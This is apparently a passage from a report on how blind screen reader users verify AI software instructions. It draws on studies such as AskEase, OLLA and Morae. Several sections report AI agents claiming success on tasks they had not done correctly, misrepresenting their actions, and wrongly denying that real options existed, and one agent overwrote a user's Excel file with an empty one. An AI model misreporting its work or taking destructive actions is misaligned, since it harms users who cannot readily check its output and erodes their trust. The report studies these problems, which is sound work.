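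Citations and hedged wording can also mislead. A version label that matches the user's setup is only weak evidence that the instructions apply to that setup, because the model may have added the label to instructions for another version.

Past success is better evidence, but it takes more of it than people might expect. If an assistant is wrong with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that *n* answers in a row are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assistant with a 26% error rate would still get ten answers in a row right about 5% of the time, so ten successes don't rule out an error rate that high. By the same 5% standard, 30 successes in a row don't rule out an error rate of about 10%.

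The successes also need to involve the same kind of question. Thirty good answers about formatting in Word are weak evidence that an answer about an obscure JAWS command will be right. An update to the program or the assistant can make old successes less relevant. A user who records which answers worked, and for which program and screen reader, will have better evidence than a general impression that the assistant is usually right.

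## Checking an instruction without sight

Cues such as a version label can make an answer seem more or less likely to be right, but users can only tell whether a step works by checking it. Sighted people often do this without noticing, because they see whether a button is there as they reach for it. Screen reader users have to check as a separate task, and every method has gaps.

| Way of checking | What it can show | What it can miss |
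|---|---|---|
| Trying the step and listening | The step works on this computer | Why it failed, or what else it changed |
| Searching the interface | A control with that name is there | A control that is there but has no label |
| Asking the same model again | The model changes its answer | A mistake that the model repeats |
| Asking another model | The two models disagree | A mistake that both models make |
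| Reading documentation or forums | The step exists in a particular version | Recent changes, and features nobody has described |
| Asking a sighted person | What is on the screen | Whether the screen reader can reach it |
| Using prior knowledge | The answer contradicts something the user knows | Errors about unfamiliar programs |

### Trying the step and listening

The most direct check is to follow the instruction. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024) is a study of people who used AI to analyse data. One participant would try the steps first and, if they didn't work, search online, ask colleagues or watch YouTube videos. Another thought the only way to know whether code was correct was to put it into a programming tool.

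Trying a step takes longer with a screen reader. One woman told Kodandaram and colleagues that she tries the step, waits for the screen reader to read the result back, and sometimes undoes the step to be sure. The researchers, who relied on interviews rather than timings, write that something a sighted user does in seconds can take a blind user minutes or longer.

A user who presses Control+E in Word and hears that the paragraph is now centred knows that the shortcut works. Silence is harder to interpret, because the keystroke may do nothing, the focus may have been in the wrong window, or the command may have worked without the screen reader announcing it.

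Users can test some commands without carrying them out. In NVDA, pressing the NVDA key with 1 turns on input help, which describes what a keystroke does instead of performing it. This is a quick way to check whether an NVDA command in an answer is real. It doesn't work for Word's shortcuts, because NVDA describes only its own commands.

If an answer advises resetting a program, trying it is a bad way to check the advice, because the reset deletes the user's settings. The user needs to copy the settings first or check the advice another way.

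### Why it is hard to hear that something is missing

If an answer names a button and the user goes through the whole dialog without hearing it, the chance that the button exists anyway depends on how likely the search was to find it.

Say the user starts out 80% sure that the button exists, and *d* is the chance that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing,

chance that the button exists = 0.8 × (1 − *d*) ÷ (0.8 × (1 − *d*) + 0.2)

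| Chance that the search finds a button that exists | Chance that the button exists after a search that finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 70% | 55% |
| 50% | 67% |

A sighted user looking over a small dialog might have a 98% chance of finding the button if it exists. If they don't see it, they can be fairly confident that it isn't there. If unlabelled controls reduce a screen reader user's chance to 70%, the button is still slightly more likely to exist than not when they fail to find it.

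These figures are illustrative, and the real ones vary by program. If a developer has labelled every control, searching by ear can be almost as conclusive as searching by eye, though slower.

Going through the same dialog again won't reveal an unlabelled button, so a different kind of search is more useful. In Word for Windows, for example, Alt+Q moves to a box where the user can type the name of a command. If such a search would find half of the buttons that the first one missed, a second failure would lower the chance that the button exists from 55% to 38%. If instead a sighted person with a 98% chance of seeing the button if it was there looked at the dialog and didn't find it, the chance would fall from 55% to about 2%.

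A failed search also can't show that a setting is missing from places the user didn't look. If an assistant gives the right name for a setting but the wrong menu, the user can search that menu without missing anything and still wrongly conclude that the setting doesn't exist.

### Searching a device by touch

People have the same difficulty with physical devices. For *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 blind people about assembling, using and repairing household products with manuals and AI tools. An AI tool told one woman to press a button that didn't exist. "I kept running my hands over the surface," she said, and she began to doubt herself instead of the instructions.

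The researchers then watched seven other blind people attempt four tasks. They had to assemble part of a desk organiser, assemble a ring light, and set and troubleshoot a lamp timer and an alarm clock. They could use the manuals and their usual AI tools, including Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT, but not videos or volunteers. The time limit for each task was four times the average for six sighted members of the research team.

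Only one of the 28 attempts succeeded without help, when a former carpenter assembled the ring light in 10 of the 12 minutes allowed. That is 3.6%, but the paper gives an overall completion rate of 2.4%. The lower figure matches one success in 42, which is the total if setting a device and troubleshooting it count as separate tasks.

Padma Reddy and colleagues classified 64% of the AI responses as hallucinated. Some described parts that did not exist, such as a slider for choosing AM or PM on the alarm clock. In another case, an AI tool told people to listen for a click that never happened. An invented sign of success is especially harmful to someone checking by ear, because they may redo a step they had already done correctly.

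The 64% also includes answers that drifted away from the current step, so it doesn't measure invented parts alone. The low completion rate had other causes too: the desk organiser's instructions relied on diagrams, the timer's manual mixed English and Spanish when a screen reader read it, and advertisements interrupted people as they read the ring light's manual. No group attempted the tasks without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the AI tools helped or hindered people.

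Participants also tried to check their work by photographing it. They often had to retake photos that were blurry or blocked by a hand. Even when a photo was usable, the AI tools frequently described it instead of answering the question. Someone who asked whether a part was the timer's override switch might be told only that the image showed a person holding a timer.

A computer is easier to search than a lamp timer because a screen reader can read the names of most controls, so the completion rate can't be applied to software. But someone pressing Tab to look for an invented button has much the same problem as the woman with her hands on the device, because neither can tell whether the control doesn't exist or they just haven't found it.

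### Asking an AI to check an AI

Asking the same assistant again takes little effort. If it gives a different menu path the second time, the user has good reason to doubt both answers. The double check that Kalai and colleagues tested works on the same principle. If the answers agree, the user learns less, because a model can invent the same path every time.

The user also has to listen to each new answer. In *Say It My Way*, 11 blind people recorded 418 interactions with Be My AI, and the AI's replies were typically more than ten times as long as their questions. The median conversation had three turns, and the longest had 21. These conversations were about photos, but follow-up questions about software can get equally long replies.

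Agreement from another company's model, which may seem more independent, is worth less if the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about four. Even if they give the same wrong answer all four times, only about 6% of the answers they agree on will be wrong.

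Suppose that the second model repeats ten of the first model's mistakes and makes its other ten on questions that the first got right. The models will agree on 70 right answers and ten wrong ones, so 12.5% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. That is better than 20%, but much worse than 6%.

Different models make some of the same mistakes about software. Researchers tested five leading models for invented software packages and found about 100 false names that all five had produced. Models trained on the same outdated tutorials could also give the same old menu path.

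When two tools disagree, the user knows that something is wrong but not which tool to believe. Some people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* switched between apps and devices to check descriptions of their surroundings. One compared TapTapSee with Seeing AI, two apps that describe images from a phone's camera, but their conflicting responses left the question unresolved.

*Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026) recommends comparing AI descriptions of scientific figures with other models' descriptions and colleagues' assessments. A sighted colleague is probably the better check, since they are less likely than another model to make the same mistake.

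### How blind people check AI work in spreadsheets

Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, observed 12 blind screen reader users as they checked AI work in spreadsheets. Each person worked on either analysing inflation figures for 162 countries from 2013 to 2023 and making a chart, or adding formulas and formatting to the marks of 100 students. Participants chose their own AI tool, most often ChatGPT, and used it with JAWS or NVDA. Sessions lasted about two hours.

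Everyone checked the AI's work, and the researchers identified five strategies:

- inspecting the spreadsheet with the screen reader and Excel's own features, such as sorting, Find and filtering by colour
- asking the same AI follow-up questions, asking for its code or reasoning, or starting a new chat
- giving the output to another AI, which nine of the 12 did
- asking a sighted person, which all but one said they would do for visual tasks
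- comparing the result with what they already knew about the data

Of the 18 errors that the researchers observed, 15 were in visual tasks, including missing charts, wrong data points, cut-off charts and cells with the wrong colour. About half of the visual errors went unnoticed, although all the participants had checked for errors and said they never fully trusted AI. They had no reliable way to find the errors, so too much trust doesn't explain why they missed them.

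Some checks made people more confident without making the answer more reliable. Models tended to fail in similar ways, so participants sometimes accepted a wrong result because separate chats or different models agreed on it. Ten participants became more confident after a model explained its reasoning, but a model can explain a wrong answer convincingly. The explanations were also easy to miss because screen readers often skipped the control that revealed them and went straight to the answer.

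The finding that people missed half of the visual errors is most relevant to software instructions with a visual result. If an assistant explains how to move a chart or colour some cells, the user may follow every step correctly and still not know whether the page looks right. If it suggests a formula, however, the user can inspect the formula and its result as text. The finding also doesn't show how often people miss an invented menu item, which usually becomes obvious when the next step is impossible.

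Participants may also have checked more than usual because the tasks required accuracy and researchers were watching. By contrast, *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) reports only three attempts to verify the data among beginners who made charts with ChatGPT. They rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 on average, although their charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws. The studies used different tasks and kinds of participants, so they don't show that blind people check more than sighted people, but they do make it hard to argue that blind users are unusually trusting.

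### Manuals, sighted people and prior knowledge

Official documentation is a stronger check than another model if it covers the user's version. A command listed in NVDA's current guide almost certainly exists, but a command's absence from the guide is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist, because documentation has gaps. A program that checked typed commands against help text wrongly rejected about one valid command in ten for this reason.

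The source that could confirm an AI's answer may be one the user couldn't use. *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* (2023), in which researchers examined their own use of AI, found that checking its output sometimes required the same help the AI was supposed to provide. One researcher used AI to summarise papers, but checking a summary properly requires reading the paper. A blind user may ask an assistant about Word because Microsoft's instructions rely on a mouse. Those instructions can confirm the name of a menu, but not the keystrokes for reaching it.

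On a forum, a user may find someone who has tried the step with the same screen reader. But a post that gives the same advice as the assistant isn't always a second opinion, because the assistant may have learned the advice from that post. If the post is out of date, it will still seem to confirm the assistant's answer.

A sighted person can often tell at once whether a button is on the screen. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* planned ahead to get sighted help when a mistake would be serious. When little was at stake, some asked whoever was nearby, including one person who checked the colour of a shirt with the driver who had come to pick them up.

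One person Padma Reddy and colleagues interviewed had to guess what to press because a sighted volunteer kept saying "press that one", then that it was the other one. A helper who doesn't use a screen reader may also find the button without knowing how to reach it from the keyboard. Participants treated human help as a last resort, partly because they had to give up some independence and wait until someone was available.

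At work, asking for help can also affect how colleagues see someone. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals, most in mid-2024 and the rest in early 2025. One of AI's main benefits was that it made them less dependent on sighted colleagues, but they were more vulnerable to hallucinations than those colleagues. Some found errors exhausting or even impossible to detect, so they went back to asking colleagues despite worrying about their reputation, and lost some of the independence AI had given them. Others chose not to use AI or used it despite the risk.

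Prior knowledge is the quickest check because it needs no other source. A participant in *More Than Just Access* caught a measurement error because they knew the subject, though the AI had given no sign of doubt. Some people use what they know to test a tool. A participant in *Misfitting With AI* tried Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it named brands that the bar didn't sell. Someone could test a new assistant by first asking about a program they know well.

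Touch and hearing provide evidence that doesn't depend on AI. One participant in that study could tell beans from corn by shaking the can. Another rejected an app's suggestion that a package was an ice pop because it felt like a pack of corn on the cob. A computer offers fewer such checks, since most information reaches a blind user through the screen reader. If a button is unlabelled, the label is missing from both the speech and the braille output.

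### When is a check worth the time?

Checking every answer would be a poor use of time. A simple rule is to check when

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose an instruction has a 20% chance of being wrong.

| What an error would cost | Average loss without a check | Five-second glance | Four-minute search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | Worth it | Not worth it |
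| Two hours restoring lost settings | 24 minutes | Worth it | Worth it |

If a wrong instruction would waste ten minutes, a five-second check is worthwhile for a sighted user. A blind user who needs four minutes to check is better off trying the step, unless the chance of error is above 40%. If a wrong instruction would waste two hours, the four-minute check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 3%.

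Two people can be equally sceptical and still behave differently because checking takes one of them much longer. If a study found that blind users checked fewer answers than sighted users, that alone wouldn't show that they were gullible or irrational. The researchers would also need to know how much time and effort each check took and what was at stake.

The rule also fits what people describe doing. Three of the four factors that Adnin and Das identified correspond to its parts. Believability affects the user's estimate of the chance of error, the stakes are the loss an error would cause, and verifiability determines how much effort checking takes. In *Misfitting With AI*, participants avoided using AI for tasks where errors were likely and hard to detect, such as looking for stains on clothes.

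Sighted people also skip checks to save time. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI results at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. One person explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." A quarter described comparing results with other sources, but only a few mentioned using a second AI tool. Since people described their habits in their own words, some may have used methods they didn't mention.

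The simple rule assumes that a check catches every error. If an error is 20% likely and would waste ten minutes, a check that catches only half of errors saves one minute on average instead of two, so a 90-second check would take longer than it saves. This is a particular problem for steps with visual results, because the checks that blind people can do alone may miss many errors.

Users also need a realistic idea of how often the assistant is wrong. Someone who believes that only 1% of answers are wrong would expect to lose just over a minute on average, even with two hours of settings at stake, and would reasonably skip the four-minute search. If the true error rate is 20%, that is a bad decision. Users who blame themselves when an instruction fails can go on believing that the assistant is rarely wrong.

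Limiting the damage from a wrong answer can take less time than checking the answer. Suppose saving a copy of the settings takes two minutes and restoring them takes five. If the answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, saving and restoring take three minutes on average, which is less than a four-minute search. The copy also protects the user from errors that a check would have missed.

### Why people switch between forums and AI

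Kodandaram and colleagues explain switching with information foraging theory, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed. According to the theory, people try to find as much useful information as they can with the least effort, and move to another source when the current one no longer seems worth it.

Blind users of a forum spend most of their effort searching for a thread and listening to it before they have an answer. An AI assistant answers quickly, but checking the answer takes most of the effort. The people Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed left forums when navigation became overwhelming, and left AI tools when invented steps made checking too much work. They didn't all use the two in the same order. The paper describes forums as participants' first stop in one passage and AI as an easier starting point in another.

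A rough calculation shows why switching from AI to a forum can make sense. Suppose it takes five minutes to get an AI answer and test it. A forum thread takes 30 minutes and contains a working solution three times out of four, so the average time per solution is 40 minutes. If the AI is right 80% of the time, it takes about six minutes per solution and is the better place to start, but if it is right only 10% of the time, it takes 50 minutes and the forum is better.

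The user usually doesn't know in advance whether the assistant can answer their question. Each failed answer is a sign that it may not be able to, so asking again is less likely to help than the calculation suggests. It therefore makes sense to start with AI and turn to a forum after a few failures, even for someone who thinks forums are more reliable.

Forum answers need checking too. One man told the researchers that he sometimes spends half an hour trying every suggestion in a thread, only to find that none of them works. The advantage of a forum is that other people may already have reported whether a solution worked for them.

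When a user consults a forum to check an AI answer rather than to find a new one, listening to a 30-minute thread to confirm a menu path uses up most of the time saved by asking the AI. By the rule above, that check makes sense only when a mistake would have serious consequences.

Most switching between apps may not be done to check an answer. Of the 15 people Padma Reddy and colleagues interviewed about household products, 12 started with one app and moved to another when the instructions were incomplete or confusing. Only two deliberately compared apps, photographing the same page with each and acting only if the results matched. The others were mainly looking for an answer they could use.

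Switching also makes it easier to lose one's place. One participant began with Be My AI, asked ChatGPT what its instructions meant, and then went through 10 to 15 YouTube videos. By the time they found one with enough detail, they had forgotten which step they were on.

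## What makes answers more reliable and easier to check

Blind users would have less reason to switch between apps if the first answer were right more often, or if they could tell quickly that it was wrong. Researchers and companies have come up with several remedies but tested only some of them.

| Remedy | What it could fix | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model the screen and documentation | Fabricated, outdated and misapplied steps | Two tests of one assistant, AskEase |
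| A stored profile of the user's setup | Commands for the wrong screen reader | Blind users ask for it |
| A stated result to listen for | Doubt about whether a step worked | Blind users ask for it |
| "I don't know" in place of a guess | Fabricated steps | A written instruction to do this didn't always work |
| An assistant built on screen reader documentation | Errors about rare commands | A product exists, without a published accuracy figure |
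| Review by a second model | Visual or vague wording, and some wrong steps | Proposed for how-to answers |
| An agent that does the task | Having to find the controls | Studies with blind users, with mixed results |

### Letting the assistant read the screen

AskEase, the NVDA add-on that gave wrong menu paths for Chrome, is the best tested of these remedies. Chen and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and Fudan University, designed it to collect the details that users often leave out. Along with the question, it sends the model:

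- a screenshot of the desktop, with a red border around the control that has the focus
- the name and version of the program, and the name, type and shortcut of the focused control
- relevant passages from software documentation
- the earlier questions and answers in the conversation

The version number can prevent outdated steps, and the screenshot can make up for a missing label. The documentation helps only if the search finds the right passage, which is difficult when users don't know the program's terms. Chen and colleagues therefore had a smaller model write five rewordings of each passage for the search to match.

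AskEase prompts the model to favour keyboard instructions, avoid purely visual descriptions, write concisely and use standard terms. Each step in the answer contains one action. The user can press a shortcut to hear the next or previous step while the focus stays in their current program, so they don't lose their place.

If a step doesn't work, the user can press another shortcut for more help. AskEase also sends a log of recent keystrokes and NVDA's speech, and assumes the user is stuck on the step they last listened to. The log can show whether the user pressed the wrong keys, pressed the right keys without effect, or heard something that didn't match the instructions.

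### How well AskEase worked

Two of the researchers, both beginners with NVDA, tried 45 tasks with the display off. The tasks came from Windows Agent Arena, a public set of computer tasks, and covered 12 programs.

| Result | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with the first answer | 18 | 40.0% |
| Completed after one to three rounds of further help | 25 | 55.6% |
| Not completed | 2 | 4.4% |

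The testers therefore completed 43 of the 45 tasks, or 95.6% (the paper reports 96.6%). One of the two failures was drawing a red circle in Paint, which required dragging the mouse.

The first answer wasn't enough for 27 tasks (60%), even though the model had access to the screen and documentation. Testers asked for help whenever they couldn't carry out a step, whatever the reason, so these first answers didn't necessarily all contain invented steps. With further help, testers completed 25 of the 27 tasks, and AskEase took only about eight seconds to produce each new answer.

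Other people might not do as well with AskEase, because the testers had helped to build it and the team had collected documentation for the programs used in its tests. Someone asking about a program outside that collection would get less help from AskEase.

In the second test, 12 blind people tried two unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel with AskEase and two similar ones with their usual tools. They had 20 minutes for each pair. They completed 18 of 24 tasks with AskEase and 6 of 24 with their usual tools. Everyone completed at least one task with AskEase, while eight people completed none with their usual tools. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with AskEase.

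The sample was small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It's harder to say what caused it, because the comparison mixes accuracy with convenience. AskEase users didn't have to describe their screen, switch windows or mention NVDA. With the usual tools, only two people said they used a screen reader or asked for non-visual instructions. One woman who hadn't named her program got directions for three or four text editors.

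Chen and colleagues didn't count the wrong steps people received under each condition, so AskEase may have given more accurate answers, answers that were easier to follow, or both. They also didn't test AskEase without the screenshots or without the documentation, which would have shown how much each contributed. Researchers could test accuracy more fairly by giving an ordinary chat assistant the same details in writing.

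AskEase still made some mistakes. It told one participant to press Control+1 to open Excel's formatting settings, but another program was already using that shortcut. He recognised the conflict and mentioned it in his next question, and AskEase gave him an alternative. It gave another participant a formula that referred to the wrong cell, probably because the cells were too small to read in the screenshot.

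A third participant wanted seven-digit ID numbers with leading zeros, but asked how to make the numbers "start with 0". AskEase took this to mean adding a single zero to each. Such instructions can work at every step and still produce the wrong result. Documentation would not reveal what she meant, so the assistant would have to ask her.

Reading the screen also creates a privacy risk. AskEase sends desktop screenshots, which may include a private message or a bank balance, to a model on someone else's server. Chen and colleagues suggest running models on the user's own computer, but they found that Gemma 3, a smaller model that can run locally, was less accurate than GPT-5 at recognising what was on the screen.

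### A profile of the user's setup

Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed 14 people about forums and AI, and eight wanted answers for their own combination of screen reader and browser. One said, "If I could just tell it once that I'm using JAWS with Chrome".

ChatGPT already offers two ways to do this: its Memory feature and Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own standing instructions. Interviewees found both hard to set up, but a user who succeeds could make one Custom GPT for JAWS on their PC and another for VoiceOver on their phone, which should reduce the risk of mixing up the two screen readers.

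AskEase needs less setup because it runs inside NVDA and reads the program's version from the computer. Morae (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), another research prototype, is a browser assistant that stores the user's choice of screen reader and includes it in every request to the model. When someone asks how to find recent emails in Gmail, Morae can explain how to open NVDA's list of links and select the inbox from there.

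A profile should reduce misapplied steps, but it can't supply a command the model hasn't learned. If the profile lists JAWS, the model may invent a JAWS command instead of giving a VoiceOver one. No study seems to have compared answers to the same software questions with and without a stored profile.

### A result to listen for

Ten of the 14 interviewees preferred separate steps to long paragraphs, and participants also wanted checkpoints within the steps. One wanted the assistant to say, "If it worked, you should hear this."

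With a good checkpoint, a user can quickly tell whether a step is right. Suppose 20% of steps are wrong, and the user hears the expected words after 90% of right steps but only 5% of wrong ones.

| What the user hears | Chance that the step was wrong |
|---|---|
| The promised words | About 1% |
| Something else, or nothing | About 70% |

However, a model can invent the words a screen reader is supposed to say as easily as it invents a menu. In the tests with household devices, for example, people listened for a click that the model had invented. The wording should therefore come from documentation or from a recording of the screen reader.

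AskEase logs NVDA's speech and could use it for this purpose, but its published rules for answers don't require them to state a result. Users can instead ask AskEase to describe the screen after a step. Participants sometimes typed their own questions to check a step, and seven of the 63 were about their current state, such as "Is my current operation correct?" However, the same model writes the instructions and checks the result, so if it misreads the screen, both the instructions and the check may be wrong.

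### Getting the model to say "I don't know"

Many of the interviewees also wanted assistants to admit when they don't know, and the simplest way to achieve that is to tell the model to. AskEase's model has standing instructions to state its uncertainty instead of guessing, and to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous.

The model invented menu paths for Chrome despite the instruction in its prompt. The instruction may have reduced the number of invented paths, but this failure shows that a sentence in a prompt isn't a dependable safeguard. The choice of model may matter more, since current models differ widely in how often they guess.

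An assistant that admits it doesn't know also needs to offer another way to find the answer. It could search for the command in the program, name the relevant manual, or help the user write a forum post that includes their version and what they have already tried.

### Assistants built on screen reader documentation

Freedom Scientific, which makes JAWS, offers a chat assistant called FSCompanion. The company's *FSCompanion* page describes it as drawing on JAWS help and training material and on Microsoft's support content. It answers questions about JAWS, Windows, web browsing, Word, Excel, Outlook and PowerPoint, with an emphasis on keystrokes. It is available in JAWS 2025 and later, according to the support article *JAWS – Use FSCompanion to get speedy JAWS help*.

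A JAWS user opens it by pressing Insert+Space and then F1. JAWS reads the answer automatically, and focus stays in the question box for a follow-up. The user can review earlier answers with the H key, which moves between headings. This avoids the navigation problem that Ozer had with ChatGPT in Safari.

FSCompanion should be less likely than a general assistant to confuse JAWS with another screen reader, because JAWS is the only screen reader its material covers. It also has a source for uncommon JAWS commands that a general model may have rarely seen. This narrow focus is a disadvantage for people who use other screen readers. Anyone can open FSCompanion in a browser, but an NVDA user might get JAWS keystrokes.

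Freedom Scientific warns on the page that keystrokes and descriptions may be wrong if someone asks in a language other than English, because the documentation is in English. General assistants often omit specific caveats like this. The page doesn't give an accuracy figure for English answers, and there seems to be no independent test. It also doesn't explain what FSCompanion does when the documentation has no answer, which is when AskEase went wrong.

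Freedom Scientific could fairly easily measure the accuracy of answers about JAWS commands, since it has the complete list of commands. Accuracy would be harder to measure for questions about Word or Outlook, because Microsoft can change those programs at any time.

### Having a second model review the answer

Kodandaram and colleagues propose a system in which one model writes an answer and others correct it before the user hears it. These other models would check the facts, remove vague or visual instructions and combine scattered pieces into a single set of steps. The researchers cite similar systems that improved results on other tasks, but they didn't build or test one for software help.

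A second model reviewing an answer would probably catch some faults more reliably than others. It can detect from the text alone that "click the green button" relies on sight or that "adjust the preferences" doesn't name a setting. Detecting an invented menu requires accurate information about the software's real menus, and the reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the first.

Reviewers can also reject good answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 12 of those and eight correct ones. Eight of the remaining 80 answers are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 10%. But the user loses eight answers that would have worked, unless the first model can replace them.

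A reviewer with evidence the first model lacked should do better than one relying on memory. It could look up each keystroke in the screen reader's manual or search the open program for each control, as models in the link experiments tested whether an address worked.

Morae uses GPT-4o to carry out tasks in a browser, and the user can ask a different company's model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check the screen afterwards. Peng and colleagues tested how well Morae decided when to stop and ask the user a question, but that test didn't measure how often Gemini's checks were correct.

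### When an agent does the task

An agent operates the program for the user, which changes what can go wrong and who has to deal with it. The user asks for a table or a wider margin, and the agent clicks and types until it decides the job is done.

| Problem | When the user follows instructions | When an agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| A control doesn't exist | The user searches for it by ear | The action fails, and the agent can look again |
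| A control has no label | The user may never find it | The agent may recognise it in a screenshot |
| The result is wrong | The user at least knows which steps they took | The user may not know what the agent changed |
| A step does damage | The user can stop before taking it | The agent may take it before the user knows |

When one participant in the AskEase study could use his own tools, he had a coding agent do his two Excel tasks. He finished both in under eight minutes, faster than anyone else in the study. Along the way, the agent replaced his Excel file with an empty one. He was a programmer and knew how to recover, but he could continue only after making a copy of the file by hand.

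*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with blind users. Eight people used an agent called OLLA on their own Windows computers for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 programs. OLLA ran on GPT-5, which received a screenshot and a list of the program's controls before each action.

GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands, made some progress on another 34.3%, and failed outright on the rest. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models, which had success rates between 37.9% and 48.5%, though newer models may do better.

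GPT-5 still invented controls even when it had a list of the real ones. In 147 of its 597 unsuccessful attempts (24.6%), it tried something that didn't match the screen. This category includes both made-up control names and clicks in the wrong place, so the share involving made-up names is smaller. An invented name at least makes the action fail, whereas a misplaced click might activate something else.

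In another 17.1% of its unsuccessful attempts, it followed a familiar procedure that didn't fit, such as using Word's steps in OneNote. A person following instructions that don't fit the task has the same problem.

The agents also made the opposite mistake of denying that a real option existed. When asked to set custom margins in Word, one agent reported that there was no such option. A sighted user could open the margins menu and see the option, but a blind user might believe the agent.

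The success rate applies only to what these eight people chose to try. Some avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some gave up on a type of task after the agent failed at it several times. Many commands were also variations on the same request, such as tables of different sizes. The researchers counted only 304 distinct tasks, so the result is less certain than it would be with 1,258 separate tests.

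### Checking what the agent did

An agent that fails but reports success leaves the user with a mistake they don't know about, whereas admitting the failure would only have wasted some time. Before building Morae, Peng and colleagues gave an earlier agent to four blind or low-vision people for a week. The agent ran on GPT-4, which is long out of date. It reported completing 484 tasks, and the researchers then checked whether it had.

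| Outcome of tasks that the agent reported as complete | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly completed | 189 | 39% |
| Clearly failed | 113 | 23% |
| Done without a necessary detail, such as a travel date | 107 | 22% |
| Done by choosing among several valid options without asking | 75 | 15% |

The last group isn't always a failure. If someone asks for the cheapest sparkling water and several flavours cost the same, any of them fits the request. Counting those tasks as successes would raise the share from 39% to about 55%. But interviews about a sample of tasks showed that in 95% of the cases with unclear choices, participants hadn't realised there was more than one option.

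Sighted users also get misleading reports from AI, including from newer models. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts Reddit complaints about agents into categories, and one of the main ones is agents that misrepresent what they have done.

People can overlook an agent's errors even when they have a list of its actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important mistakes when they reviewed a detailed record of an agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

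Sighted people can also watch an agent as it works and take over if it goes wrong. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) point out in *A11y-CUA Dataset* that blind users can't easily do the same because they get little accessible feedback. OpenAI's Operator showed its remote browser as a stream of pictures, which a screen reader can't inspect. Participants in the Morae study found Operator easy to instruct but difficult to check.

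Morae works in the user's own browser and plays different sounds when it clicks, types, finishes an action or needs an answer. Ten blind or low-vision people rated their awareness of its results at 6.4 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for Operator. Those ratings measure how informed people felt, not whether they noticed errors.

Morae also stops when the user has a choice to make. Participants completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, but they took about 129 seconds per task with Morae and 87 with Operator. In a separate test without users, Morae succeeded at 65.6% of the tasks that required a question, compared with 50.8% for Operator. On tasks that required no question, Morae succeeded at 44.8% and Operator at 55.5%. Morae's questions are therefore most useful when the request is unclear or a mistake would be serious.

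Participants in the OLLA study wanted that kind of control. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." They also wanted explanations. Another said that sometimes "I just need it to tell me where I am".

Smaller studies also report both benefits and frustrations. People who tried *Insight* (2026), a phone assistant, preferred its short overviews of the screen to the many swipes that TalkBack required, but some couldn't interrupt it during long summaries. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026) followed one low-vision technology expert using the AI browser Comet, and found that it reduced the effort of browsing but gave the user limited control.

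### Can an agent test instructions first?

In principle, an assistant could try its own instructions before giving them to the user. If they relied on a menu that didn't exist, the attempt would fail and the user would never see them. The assistant would need to work on a copy of the document, or in a separate installation of the program, so that a mistake couldn't damage anything.

For a screen reader user, the agent would also have to use the keyboard, because a successful mouse click doesn't show that the user can reach the same button. When Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 everyday tasks, it completed 47 when it could use the mouse and 25 when it could use only the keyboard.

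At that level, an agent would reject many instructions that a skilled screen reader user could follow, so its successes would be more informative than its failures. If it completed a task from the keyboard, the assistant could give the user the exact keystrokes that worked and the program's version. The agent would still need to run the screen reader during the test to find out what the user should hear.
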